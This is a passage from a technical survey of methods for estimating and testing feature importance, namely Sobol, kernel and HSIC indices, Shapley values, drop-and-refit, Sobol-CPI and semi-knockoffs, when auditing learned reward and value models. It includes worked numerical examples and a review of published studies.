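Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, used a different shortcut to calculate exact Shapley effects for simulations with 50 features. Each output was a sum of parts, and each part depended on its own block of at most four features, independent of the other blocks. The effects could therefore be computed separately for each part. With this method, 20 features in five blocks of four would need 5 × 16 = 80 subsets instead of about a million. However, an auditor rarely knows that a reward model's score can be split this way.

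### Projected forests

The computing time for drop-and-refit grows with the square of the number of features, because more features mean more forests and each forest takes longer to fit. Bénard and colleagues describe a way to remove a feature from an existing forest. Suppose a tree splits on length at 200 words. To predict without length, the auditor sends the response down both branches at this split and every other split on length, so the response reaches several leaves instead of one. The training responses also go down both branches at these splits, and the prediction uses the ones that reach exactly the same set of leaves.

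For $N$ trees, $n$ examples, $p$ features and $B$ random frequencies to approximate the MMD at each split, they give the costs as

$$\text{refitting: } O\big(BN\,p^2\,n\log(n)^2\big), \qquad \text{projection: } O\big(BN\,n\log(n)^3\big).$$

Taken at face value, the formulas imply that projection needs about 43 times less computation with 20 features and 10,000 responses, and over 100,000 times less with 1,000 features. These ratios are rough because such formulas leave out constant factors, and elsewhere the paper's formula for the computation in a single fit has one factor of $\log n$ instead of two. The auditor also has to train the original forest.

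The drawback is that the trees chose their splits while length was available. If they nearly always split on word count and seldom on character count, ignoring the word-count splits leaves them with little information about length and makes word count look harder to replace than it is. Bénard and colleagues prove that the projected estimate converges to the same index as refitting, under assumptions that give every feature some chance of being chosen at each split. But the proof is for large samples, and their simulations used refitting. With 20 features, refitting takes only minutes, so the auditor has little reason to risk this error. With several hundred, the auditor could use projection to find candidates, then refit for the most important ones.

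### Lazy training

A neural network has no splits to ignore. Lazy training instead approximates the retrained network by making a small adjustment to the weights of the full one. Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, developed a version for yes-or-no outputs:

1. Train the network on all the features.
2. Replace the feature under study with its mean in every example.
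3. Treat the network as a linear function of its weights near their trained values, and find the change in the weights that best fits the labels, with a penalty on large changes.
4. Apply the change to the network and record how much the held-out log loss rises.

The third step is a penalised logistic regression, which has a single best solution and is easier to compute than a full retraining.

One test of lazy training used images of handwritten eights and nines, with regions of the image as features. For the bottom half of the image, retraining gave an importance of 0.075 and lazy training gave 0.129, 1.72 times as high. Replacing the pixels with their means without any adjustment gave 1.050, 14 times the retrained value. For a small region where the lower loop of the eight closes, lazy training gave a value only 7% higher than retraining. Lazy training therefore seems adequate for finding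 the important regions, but less so for comparing how important they are.

It is less clear whether the method saves time. The final fit took about 4.5 seconds per region, compared with 11 to 25 seconds for retraining, but this excludes the 30 fits used to choose the penalty, which take up most of the method's running time. Even if each of these took half as long as the final fit, they would add over a minute, far more than retraining takes. The method would save time in this example only if the auditor could reuse one penalty for many features.

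Singh and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. They leave larger architectures, including transformers, and networks with very many weights relative to the number of examples to future work. The method also uses a matrix with a row and a column for every training example, so 10,000 examples require 100 million entries. The method might suit a small network that predicts a judge's choice from measured features, though they did not test it on preference data. A reward model built on a large language model is far too large for it at present.

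### Cheaper kernel comparisons

The MMD index also uses a matrix of similarities between all pairs of scores. At 8 bytes per entry, this matrix takes about 800 megabytes for 10,000 scores and 80 gigabytes for 100,000.

One remedy is to fit the forests on all the data but compute the index on a subsample. Bénard and colleagues suggest about 1,000 points, which reduces the matrix to about a million entries however large the original sample is. They expect little loss of accuracy because the index is an average over many points. They used this subsample size in their simulation with up to 10,000 examples.

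Random Fourier features keep all the data and approximate the kernel instead. The Gaussian similarity of two scores is an average of cosine waves:

$$k(y,y') = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\cos(\omega(y-y'))\big],$$

where the frequency $\omega$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/h$, and $h$ is the bandwidth. The auditor draws a few hundred frequencies and computes $\cos(\omega y)$ and $\sin(\omega y)$ for every score. To compare two distributions, the auditor takes the difference between their average cosines and the difference between their average sines at each frequency, squares both, adds them, and averages over the frequencies. The result approximates the squared MMD, and the work grows in proportion to the number of scores instead of its square.

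This approximation introduces random error. For two scores one bandwidth apart, whose true similarity is 0.61, the standard error is 0.14 with 10 frequencies and 0.02 with 500. The distributional forest's software uses 10 by default to choose splits, where a rough comparison may be enough. For the final index, it seems sensible to use several hundred, and to use the same frequencies for every feature so that differences between features don't come from different random draws.

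### Estimators that reuse a single dataset

Barr and Rabitz point out that pick-freeze and nested loops require repeatedly running the model on new inputs. This may take too much computation, and it is impossible when the data come from an experiment. Nearest-neighbour estimators, such as Da Veiga's rank-based method, need only the existing scores.

These estimators work well for first-order indices but not for total indices, which require responses that are similar in every feature except one. Suppose 10,000 responses have features that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. On a single feature, an interval covering 0.01% of the range contains one response on average. With 19 features, a cube that contains one response on average has to cover 62% of the range of each feature, since $0.62^{19}$ is about 1/10,000, so responses in the same cube can still differ widely. A forest works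 better because it splits mostly on features that affect the output, so responses in the same leaf need not be similar in the other features.

Barr and Rabitz replace neighbours with a regression called a conditional mean embedding. For a new input $x$, it gives every training output a weight, as a distributional forest does. The vector of weights is

$$(L+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\ell(x),$$

where $L$ contains the similarities between all pairs of training inputs, $\ell(x)$ contains the similarities between $x$ and each training input, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the fit stable. The auditor can choose the penalty and the input kernel by cross-validation, which nearest neighbours and fixed bandwidths do not offer as directly. But each set of features needs its own matrix inverse. For 10,000 responses, one inverse takes on the order of $10^{12}$ operations, and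 doubling the sample multiplies this by eight. A kernel that gives equal weight to 19 features also faces much the same problem as nearest neighbours.

They also propose dividing the output's variation along a single "optimal learning sequence" of the inputs, and show that this remains valid when inputs are correlated. A search that adds the most informative remaining feature at each step would evaluate at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 sets for 20 features. This takes much less computation than Shapley effects, but the feature that enters first gets credit for everything it shares with the others, so a near-duplicate that enters later gets almost none.

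### Polynomial chaos

When model calls are expensive but the auditor can choose the inputs, a polynomial surrogate can give every Sobol index from one regression. The method is called polynomial chaos, although it has nothing to do with chaotic systems. It writes the output as a weighted sum of polynomials,

$$Y \approx c_0 + \sum_{\alpha} c_\alpha \Psi_\alpha(X),$$

where each $\Psi_\alpha$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with all the others. The right polynomials depend on the distribution of the features. For a feature that is uniform between −1 and 1, the first two are $\sqrt{3}\,x$ and $\sqrt{5}\,(3x^2-1)/2$. Multiplying polynomials in different features gives the terms for interactions.

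Because the terms are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the variance of the output is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding $c_0$. The first-order index of a feature is the share of that variance that comes from terms containing only that feature. Its total index is the share from all terms that contain it.

For example, suppose a delivery robot's value model depends on battery charge $x_1$ and distance from the charger $x_2$, both scaled to be uniform between −1 and 1, and the auditor's regression gives

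$$V = 5 + 2\,(\sqrt{3}\,x_1) - 1\,(\sqrt{3}\,x_2) + 1\,(3x_1x_2).$$

The variance is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Charge has a first-order index of 4/6 and a total index of 5/6, while distance has 1/6 and 2/6. Once the auditor has the coefficients, no further sampling is necessary.

The number of coefficients limits the degree of the polynomial. With 20 features, there are 231 terms up to degree 2, 1,771 up to degree 3 and 10,626 up to degree 4. A few thousand model calls are enough for an ordinary regression of degree 3, compared with 220,000 for pick-freeze, but 10,000 calls are not enough for degree 4 unless the auditor assumes that most coefficients are zero. Low-degree polynomials also fit sudden changes badly, such as a collapse in value when the battery falls below the charge needed to get home. The auditor should check the fit on held-out calls before using the indices.

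The squared coefficients add up to the variance only if the features are independent. In the earlier example of $Y = X_1 + X_2$ with a correlation of 0.9, both coefficients are 1 and their squares add up to 2, but the variance is 3.8. The remaining 1.8 comes from the covariance between the two terms and belongs to neither feature alone. A polynomial can still serve as a surrogate for dependent features, but the auditor must then compute the indices another way, such as by conditional sampling.

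Polynomial chaos can also approximate the MMD index of a deterministic model, because that index is a sum of Sobol numerators for transformed outputs. At each random frequency, the auditor can fit one polynomial to the cosine and one to the sine, using the same model calls. This is likely to work best with wide bandwidths, since high frequencies make even a smooth output oscillate rapidly.

### HSIC attribution for neural networks

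HSIC can score every feature from the same sample of model runs. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) measured how much time this saves in *Making Sense of Dependence*, an early application of HSIC to neural networks that explained individual decisions of image classifiers. They divided an image into 49 patches, blacked out each patch with probability 1/2, and ran the classifier on hundreds of images masked this way. A patch's importance was the HSIC between its visibility and the classifier's output. They note that pick-freeze needs $d+2$ times as many classifier calls as HSIC for an error of the same order, where $d$ is the number of patches, so 49 patches require 51 times as many.

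With 764 calls, an explanation took 0.96 seconds on average. An earlier method based on Sobol indices took 5.3 seconds, and RISE, another method that masks random parts of the image, took 8.4. For a model that locates objects in an image, an explanation took 34 seconds, compared with 155 for a version of RISE and 192 for Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values.

HSIC's explanations were not better in every test. When Novello and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels first, the classifier's score fell faster with HSIC's ranking than with rankings from RISE or the Sobol method. When they started from a black image and restored the highest-ranked pixels first, RISE did better on all four networks. They suggest that RISE does better in this test because its importance maps are more spread out.

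Part of the saving comes from reusing the sample, which doesn't require HSIC. One can also estimate first-order Sobol indices from the same masked images by comparing the average output when a patch is visible with the average when it is hidden. The Sobol method in the comparison computed total indices, which include interactions. But HSIC can measure interactions between chosen pairs of patches without further model calls, because the random masks are independent and satisfy the conditions for its decomposition. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, more than the 8.2 of the most important single patch.

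An auditor could delete random sentences from a response and score the results in the same way. This would explain the score of one response, but not what the reward model favours in general. Novello and colleagues also tested their method only on images.

### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models offer another way to avoid retraining. These pretrained networks take labelled examples and new rows as input, and predict the new rows' labels without any change to their weights. To "refit" such a model without length, the auditor deletes the length column from the examples and the new rows, then runs the model again.

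This avoids training but makes prediction require more computation, because the network has to process the labelled examples as well as the new rows. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared two such models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees and a penalised linear regression. The computation required limited their design, particularly for the foundation models. They halved the size of TabPFN-3's ensemble, estimated Shapley effects from the fitted models only in the settings with 10 features, and skipped some irrelevant features when dropping features one at a time in the settings with 50. They did not measure running times, so their study doesn't show that these refits are faster than refitting a forest.

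The accuracy results are more encouraging. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen simulated 48 settings with 200 or 1,000 examples, 10 or 50 normally distributed features, and correlations of up to 0.9 within pairs of features, so they could compare the estimates with the true importance of every feature. With drop-and-refit, both foundation models ranked the features better on average than any of the boosted trees, for all four types of output. They also estimated the features' relative importance more accurately. When the output consisted only of interactions, the typical error in a feature's share of the total importance was about 0.03 for the foundation models and 0.04 to 0.06 for boosted trees.

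With 1,000 examples, 50 features, a correlation of 0.9 and an output made up of interactions, boosted trees did better than the foundation models, identifying 75% of the important features on average, compared with 67% for TabPFN-3 and 57% for TabICLv2. For Shapley effects, the foundation models and boosted trees did about equally well. Some of the foundation models' advantage in other settings may come from the protocol, since the boosted trees kept the settings chosen for the full set of features after a feature was removed.

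The study used squared loss and noise with a constant spread, so it provides no evidence about features that change only the spread, which is its main gap for a distributional audit. It also included no reward or value models, no binary features and no samples as large as 10,000. An auditor with about 1,000 scored responses could reasonably use a foundation model as a second surrogate for the mean.

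### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method | New model calls | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features that can be set, cheap calls | Pick-freeze | $N(d+2)$ | Many calls |
| Independent features that can be set, expensive calls | Polynomial chaos | A few thousand | Poor fit to sudden changes |
| Dependent features that can be set | Conditional sampling | $N(d+1)$ | Needs a model of each feature given the others |
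| Scored texts, up to about 50 features | Drop-and-refit | None | Limited by what the surrogate has learned |
| Scored texts, hundreds of features | Projected forest, then refits for the top candidates | None | Original splits may exaggerate importance |
| Scored texts, many overlapping features | Shapley effects for groups | None | No detail within groups |

For text, these methods need no new reward model calls because they study a surrogate of the existing scores. The auditor can use the saved calls to score edited responses, which separate features that the surrogate cannot. Testing five leading candidates with 500 edited pairs each requires scoring 5,000 texts. At 0.05 seconds per call, this takes about 4 minutes, so writing and checking the edits will take far longer than scoring.

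## Telling a real effect from estimation error

Every importance value in an audit is estimated from a limited number of responses, so a feature with a small positive value may have a weak effect or none. In this section, a feature is irrelevant if it adds no information about the output once the other features are known.

### Why an irrelevant feature rarely scores zero

Indices that average squared distances, such as the MMD index, give even an irrelevant feature a positive score because two separately fitted forests never agree exactly. If each forest's predictions have an independent error with a variance of 0.02, the mean squared difference between them is 0.04. Scoring more held-out responses makes the estimate of this difference more precise but doesn't reduce it. Only better forests reduce it, although subtracting a null refit's score removes most of it from the index.

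A difference between two losses can be negative and is rarely zero. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2026) analyses linear regression with normally distributed features and proves that, for an irrelevant feature, the average error of drop-and-refit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With 20 features, a noise variance of 1 and 1,000 training examples, the average importance is −0.001, because the model without the useless feature predicts slightly better. This figure corrects a slip in the proof's constants that does not affect the rate. With more flexible models, the gap caused by estimation error can have either sign.

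### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail near zero

The usual way to get an interval is to compute the difference in squared loss for each held-out response, average the differences, and add and subtract about two standard errors. This method treats the two fitted models as fixed, which is harmless only if the feature matters.

Suppose the noise variance is 1, the auditor has 1,000 held-out responses, and chance in training has made one model better than the other by 0.001. For a feature with a true importance of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.02, so the accidental gap makes no practical difference. If the feature is irrelevant, the two models make almost the same predictions, and their losses on each response nearly cancel. If their predictions differ by 0.001 in mean square, the standard error is only 0.002, twice the gap. With 100,000 held-out responses, the standard error falls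 to 0.0002, a fifth of the gap. The interval then excludes zero because the two fitted models do differ in accuracy, even though the feature is irrelevant.

Verdinelli and Wasserman widen the interval by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is enough to cover the accidental gap in large samples. But the wider interval also hides weak effects. When Reyero Lobo and colleagues tried corrections of this kind on medical data, they found no important features.

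### Sample splitting

Williamson and co-authors (2023) proposed computing the two losses on separate halves of the data. The losses no longer cancel response by response, so the standard error of their difference stays well above zero even for an irrelevant feature. The usual normal approximation is valid again in large samples.

In the example above, each average now uses 500 responses, and the standard error for the feature with importance 0.1 rises from about 0.02 to 0.09. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect this feature only 28% of the time. Recovering the original precision would take about 21 times as many responses. Also training the two models on separate data makes both less accurate.

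The guarantee also holds only for large samples. The method declared irrelevant features important too often in simulations with 300 examples and 50 features (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026, *Semi-knockoffs*).

### Sobol-CPI

Sobol-CPI, where CPI stands for conditional permutation importance, avoids refitting the main model. To find the importance of length, the auditor:

1. fits a surrogate that predicts scores from all the features;
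2. fits a simple regression of length on the other features, and uses its shuffled errors to draw several plausible lengths for each held-out response;
3. averages the surrogate's predictions over these draws and computes the squared loss of the average;
4. subtracts the loss with the real length, and multiplies the result by $K/(K+1)$, where $K$ is the number of draws.

The average over draws stands in for the prediction of a model refitted without length. The last step corrects for using a finite number of draws. For example, if $Y = X_1$ and $X_1$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $X_2$, the unnormalised total index of $X_1$ is 0.19. Before the correction, the estimate averages 0.38 with one draw and 0.209 with ten. The correction multiplies these by 1/2 and 10/11 respectively, which gives 0.19 in both cases.

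Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that the version with one draw is doubly robust for irrelevant features, meaning that the estimate approaches zero if either the surrogate or the draws are good. If the surrogate does not use length, changing the length does not change its predictions, even if the draws are unrealistic. If the draws follow the correct distribution, responses with drawn lengths have the same average loss as responses with their real lengths, even if the surrogate is poor. Drop-and-refit lacks this protection because it relies on the errors of two separately trained models cancelling.

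In the linear case with independent training samples for the two regressions, the average error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$ instead of $1/n$. With 20 features and a noise variance of 1, the averages for an irrelevant feature are:

| Training examples | Drop-and-refit | Sobol-CPI, one draw |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.056 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | −0.0010 | 0.00002 |

Another test of Sobol-CPI used an output made of interactions, with 50 correlated features and a surrogate that combined four kinds of learner. For an important feature (true importance 0.32), Sobol-CPI and drop-and-refit both converged to the correct value. For irrelevant features, drop-and-refit's estimates varied more. Drop-and-refit also retrained the complex model for each of the 50 features, whereas Sobol-CPI trained 50 penalised linear regressions. In a similar test with boosted trees, Sobol-CPI was much faster, but when every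 model was linear, the two methods took about the same time.

One draw is best for deciding whether a feature matters, and many draws are better for measuring how much it matters. With 10,000 held-out responses, 20 features and 100 draws, the auditor needs 20 million surrogate predictions.

Double robustness applies only to irrelevant features; for relevant ones, the surrogate and the draws must both be good. It also depends on the surrogate learning to ignore irrelevant features. In simulations with 1,000 examples, most common learners did so, but nearest neighbours and support vector regression still used an irrelevant feature slightly when it was highly correlated with a relevant one. Hooker and Mentch found the same problem in forests fitted to 200 points, so an auditor with a small sample should not rely on double robustness.

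To test significance, Reyero Lobo and colleagues use one draw per response and record the change in loss. If the feature is irrelevant and the draws are exact, increases and decreases of the same size are equally likely. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks this symmetry without a standard error. With inexact draws, the false-positive rate can exceed the chosen level by up to the total variation distance between the estimated and true joint distributions of all the draws. An error of 0.0001 per response could add up to 0.1 over 1,000 responses, which would raise the bound on the false-positive rate of a 5% test to 15%.

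### Semi-knockoffs

The Wilcoxon test above needs held-out data, because a model usually has a lower loss on its training examples than on altered copies of them. Holding out data weakens the model. With 300 examples and 50 features, the boosted trees in *Semi-knockoffs* explained 91% of the variance when trained on all the data and 88.6% when some were held out.

Semi-knockoffs avoid the split by replacing the feature on both sides of the comparison. The auditor draws one replacement length using the other features, and a second using the other features and the score. If length is irrelevant, adding the score does not improve the prediction of length, so the two draws have the same distribution and either is equally likely to give the lower loss. If the reward model scores long responses higher, the second draw tends to be longer for high-scoring responses, which brings the surrogate's predictions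 closer to their scores. A Wilcoxon test on the two sets of losses gives a p-value for any surrogate, including one trained on the same responses.

The guarantee holds at any sample size, but only if the auditor knows the true average of the feature given the other features, with and without the score. In practice, the auditor must estimate both. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, for regressions with a particular penalty and under regularity conditions, the two sets of losses have nearly the same distribution when the feature is irrelevant. They only conjecture that this keeps the test valid. In their simulations, the test controlled false positives even with 400 features and 300 examples, where two competing methods failed. It also detected more real effects than a test that held out data, except with a neural network whose accuracy barely dropped when data was held out.

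The method can also limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected. Each feature gets a statistic that is equally likely to be positive or negative if the feature is irrelevant, so the number below $-t$ estimates how many irrelevant features lie above $t$. The auditor picks the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features at or below } -t}{\text{number of features at or above } t} \le q.$$

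For $q = 0.2$, the rule selects either no features or at least five. When only three features matter in an audit, it will often select nothing, so separate p-values would be more useful.

Sobol-CPI and semi-knockoffs can both miss a feature that changes only the spread of the scores, because an ordinary surrogate predicts the mean. An auditor could instead use a surrogate that predicts a distribution, with log loss, but the published experiments use ordinary regression and classification models.

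### Permutation tests with HSIC

An HSIC test needs no surrogate and can detect changes in spread. The auditor computes the HSIC between length and score, shuffles the scores 999 times, and recomputes the HSIC after each shuffle. If 9 of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original, the p-value is $(1+9)/(1+999) = 0.01$.

Shuffling breaks every link between length and score, including links that run through other features, so the test checks whether the two are independent, not whether they are independent given the other features. If $Y = X_1$ and $X_2$ is correlated with $X_1$, the test will reject independence for $X_2$ even though the model ignores it. The test can also miss a relevant feature. If the score is the product of two fair coins worth −1 or +1, each coin alone is independent of the score, though together they determine it.

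To test dependence on length given the other features, the auditor can keep the HSIC statistic but replace the shuffled lengths with draws from the distribution of length given those features. This is a conditional randomisation test, which Candès and co-authors proposed in 2018. Reyero Lobo and colleagues explain that its false-positive rate is exact if the auditor knows the feature's conditional distribution.

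All these tests assume independent examples, but 16 responses to the same prompt are not independent. The auditor can account for this by shuffling scores only within each prompt for the HSIC test, and by averaging the loss differences over each prompt for the Wilcoxon tests, so that each prompt contributes one value.

### When equally accurate models disagree

A significant result for one fitted model may not hold for another that predicts about as well. Suppose the output is $X_1$ plus noise with a variance of 1, and $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $X_1$. A model that predicts $X_1$ has a squared loss of 1, and one that predicts the average of $X_1$ and $X_2$ has a loss of 1.05. If $X_2$ varies independently of $X_1$, it contributes nothing to the variance of the first model's output but 0.25 to the variance of the second's.

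Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, and the set of all models whose loss lies below some threshold is a Rashomon set. An auditor can report each feature's lowest and highest importance across the set instead of a single value. The relevant set for auditing one deployed reward model is the surrogates that fit its scores almost equally well. A claim about what reward models learn from a preference dataset requires the set of reward models that fit that dataset almost equally well.

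Unmeasured features widen this range. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, consider the best predictor that uses both measured and unmeasured features. Fixing the unmeasured features at some value turns this predictor into a function of the measured features alone. If every such function has a loss below a threshold on the observed data, they all belong to the Rashomon set for that threshold. The range of importance across the set, widened for sampling error, then gives bounds on importance that account for the unmeasured features.

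For losses between 0 and 1, a set of at most a million models and 10,000 responses, the sampling correction raises the threshold by only 0.03 at 95% confidence. Choosing the threshold itself is harder, and Donnelly and colleagues leave it to the analyst because it depends on unmeasured features. Reward model A in the earlier example scores only the amount of detail, which is unmeasured, so its score is constant once detail is fixed. The threshold must then be high enough to admit constant predictions. These ignore length, so the range for length includes zero, which is the correct value. An auditor who assumed that the measured features captured most of the detail would have chosen a lower threshold, and the range might have excluded zero.

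The credit-risk example shows how much the choice of features can matter. The share of a borrower's accounts that carry a balance appeared significant when it was the only feature. As other features were added, its interval came to include zero, while an external risk score remained significant.

Existing algorithms can find Rashomon sets for sparse decision trees and some other simple models. That makes the method practical for some surrogates but not for reward models built on large language models.

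### Checks to run

The simplest check is to add random features to the surrogate's inputs. Pure noise is too easy to reject, so Reyero Lobo and colleagues used a noisy function of the real features, which is correlated with them but irrelevant. A column of conditional draws of length works similarly. With 20 such columns, an irrelevant length measure that behaves like them would outrank them all in only one of 21 audits on average. If real length ranks among them, the auditor has no evidence that it matters. The auditor can also run the significance test on 100 fresh random columns. About five should have p-values below 0.05, and more than ten would suggest that the test is invalid.

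An auditor can check for false positives by adding random features, and for missed effects by adding a feature whose effect is known. Suppose the centred scores have a variance of 1. The auditor flips a coin for each response, adds 0.5 to the score for heads, subtracts 0.5 for tails, and includes the coin as a feature. The coin contributes 0.25 to a total variance of 1.25, so its total index should be 0.20. A result of 0.05 would mean the surrogate misses most of the coin's effect and may be missing real effects too. To test sensitivity to spread, the auditor can add a second coin and, when it lands heads, double the score's distance from the surrogate's prediction. This coin's Sobol index for the mean should be near zero, but its MMD index should be clearly positive. A forest like the one in Chapelle and colleagues' simulation would fail this check.

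Repeating the analysis with new seeds shows how much the surrogate's randomness changes the results. If two features swap ranks between seeds, their order is unreliable. Varying only the seed understates the uncertainty because every run uses the same responses. The auditor should therefore also resample whole prompts.

The auditor should read all these results alongside the surrogate's held-out fit. If the surrogate explains 20% of the variance in scores, a low importance for politeness is only weak evidence about its role in the other 80%.

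The last check is to repeat the analysis on a second reference distribution, such as the current policy's responses instead of the preference data. A changed ranking may be real, since importance depends on which inputs the auditor averages over. The auditor can test this by applying the first surrogate to the second set of responses. If it predicts the reward model's scores well, the ranking changed because the mix of responses did. If its accuracy drops sharply, the surrogate does not approximate the reward model on these responses, and the auditor should fit a new one before interpreting the change.

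### What a report should contain

In their earlier paper on defining importance measures, Reyero Lobo and colleagues recommend choosing the index first, then a way to estimate it, then a statistical guarantee. An audit report should state all three, since a p-value means little without the quantity it refers to. For a reader to judge the result, the report also needs:

- the exact model or copies audited, and the output analysed, including any centring by prompt;
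- every feature tried, including those later discarded, and how the auditor measured each one;
- the source of the responses, with the number of prompts and of responses per prompt;
- the denominator of each index and, for kernel indices, the results at several bandwidths;
- the surrogate's held-out fit, and intervals that reflect both seeds and prompts;
- the scores of the random and planted features beside those of the real ones.

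A usable finding might read: "On 10,000 responses to 625 prompts, dropping length raised the surrogate's squared loss by 6% of the variance in centred scores (95% interval 4% to 8%). The largest increase for any of 20 random features was 0.4%." This gives the size of the effect, the responses it applies to, and how far it exceeds the noise.

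## Results on learned reward and value models

No published study appears to have computed Sobol, HSIC or MMD indices for the input features of a reward model trained on human preferences, or applied Bénard and colleagues' MMD drop-and-refit to one, though a limited search could have missed such work. Researchers have instead studied what drives value models' predictions and policies' responses to uncertainty about their reward, and how a reward model's score changes when someone edits the text it scores or its internal state.

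The closest application of Sobol indices to text is in classifiers. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes a method that splits a classifier's internal activations into recurring patterns, called concepts, and scales each concept up or down with a random mask. The total Sobol index of a mask measures the importance of its concept. If the masks are independent, Sobol's decomposition holds even for concepts that usually occur together in real text, although some masked combinations will be unrealistic. An auditor could apply the method to a reward model by recording the reward score instead of the class probability.

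### Early studies of learned rewards

Michaud and colleagues believed their 2020 study was the first to apply neural network interpretability methods to reward functions. They used saliency maps, which show how much altering a pixel or blurring a region of an image changes the reward. They trained their reward models by regression on the true reward, so human error did not contribute to the faults they found.

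An agent moved through a grid toward a goal in one of two corners and earned a reward of 1 for reaching it. The true reward depends on where the goal was before the move, but the saliency map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the image after the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model gave 1 whenever no goal was visible, since the agent hides the goal by standing on it. They confirmed this with hand-made images. The learned reward was close to 1 when the grid had no goal, and it fell close to 0 when there was a goal in each corner and the agent stood on one of them. In the video game Seaquest, the most salient region was the score display, which changes when the player earns a reward.

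However, these faults did not reliably lead to bad policies. In a grid with two goals, the learned reward gave the wrong values, yet policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. A learned reward's sensitivity to a feature therefore doesn't establish what a policy trained on it will do.

One reason is that very different rewards can favour the same behaviour. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use a known result about potential shaping, which changes a reward to

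$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after action $a$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\Phi$ is any function of the state. The change never alters which of two policies earns the higher expected return, but it can completely change an importance index.

Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for each delivery, deliveries happen on 1% of steps, and half of all steps bring the robot closer to the customer. The direction of a step then accounts for about 1% of the variance in reward. Shaping with $\Phi$ equal to minus the distance to the customer and $\gamma$ close to 1 adds about 1 to the reward for a step toward the customer and subtracts about 1 for a step away. This raises the share of variance due to direction to about 99% without changing the best policy.

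Jenner and Gleave search for the shaping potential that makes the reward as sparse or as smooth as possible, then display the simplified reward. In gridworlds, this recovered simple rewards from heavily shaped ones. Reward models trained on synthetic preferences remained noisy after simplification, which suggests that they contained real errors and not just harmless shaping. An auditor could simplify a robot's reward model this way before computing an index. For a text reward model that scores one complete response, shaping can only add a constant for each prompt, which centring the scores by prompt already removes.

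### Value predictions and performance

Several groups explained value models with SHAP, a software package that computes Shapley values for single predictions. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, examined what these values mean and proposed the framework Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL).

The first example is a grid of four squares in two rows, with a goal beyond the upper row. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 10. The best action is always to go north, which gives a return of 9 from the upper row and 8 from the lower. Under this policy, the agent is equally likely to be in each of the four squares.

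When neither coordinate is known, the predicted return is the average of 8, 8, 9 and 9, or 8.5. In square 1, learning that $y = 1$ lowers the prediction by 0.5, to 8. If $x = 1$ is already known, the position must be square 1 or 3, where the average is still 8.5, so learning that $y = 1$ also lowers the prediction by 0.5. The change is the same in both orders, so the Shapley value of $y$ in square 1 is −0.5.

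| Square | $x$ | $y$ | Return from going north | Contribution of $y$ to the prediction | Contribution of $y$ to performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 9 | +0.5 | 0 |

The last column is zero because the agent goes north whether or not it observes $y$. Hiding the coordinate would cost it nothing.

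A Sobol index has the same limitation as the Shapley values of the prediction. The return has a variance of 0.25 across the four squares, all of it due to $y$, so $y$ has a first-order and a total index of 1. A kernel index divided by the total kernel variation would also be 1. Averaging the Shapley values would not give a useful global measure, because the contributions of $y$ cancel. Every feature's contributions cancel when we average over the same states that define the conditional expectations, which is why global indices use squares or distances.

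To measure how much each feature contributes to an agent's performance, Beechey and colleagues hide some features from the agent in one state. The agent then chooses each action there with the average probability that its original policy gives the action across all states matching the features it can still observe. They compute the expected return of this altered policy for every subset of features, then calculate Shapley values from those returns. In a global version, they hide the features in every state.

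In Tic-Tac-Toe, attributing the value model's predictions can make essential features look useless. When an optimal agent plays an optimal opponent, every game ends in a draw. The reward is 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so the predicted return is always 0 and all nine squares get a contribution of 0. But in one position, the opponent's two marks show that the agent has to block. An agent that cannot observe them may lose, so those squares matter for performance. Sobol indices are undefined for these predictions because the predicted return has no variance.

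Beechey and colleagues chose these examples because their policy or value is constant, which is uncommon in practice. But the two kinds of attribution also differed persistently in a randomly built grid with 80 states.

Observing a feature can also make performance worse. In a simulated taxi task, the agent must collect a passenger before driving to the destination. Knowing the destination but not the passenger's location makes the agent more likely to drive there too early, so the destination has a negative contribution in that state. Sobol and MMD indices cannot show this because they are never negative.

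Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, develop the approach into a theory that separately explains an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. They criticise earlier work for confusing the three. On their view, attributing a value model's predictions to features is legitimate if the result isn't presented as an explanation of performance. An auditor may well care about the predictions, for example because developers use them to train the policy.

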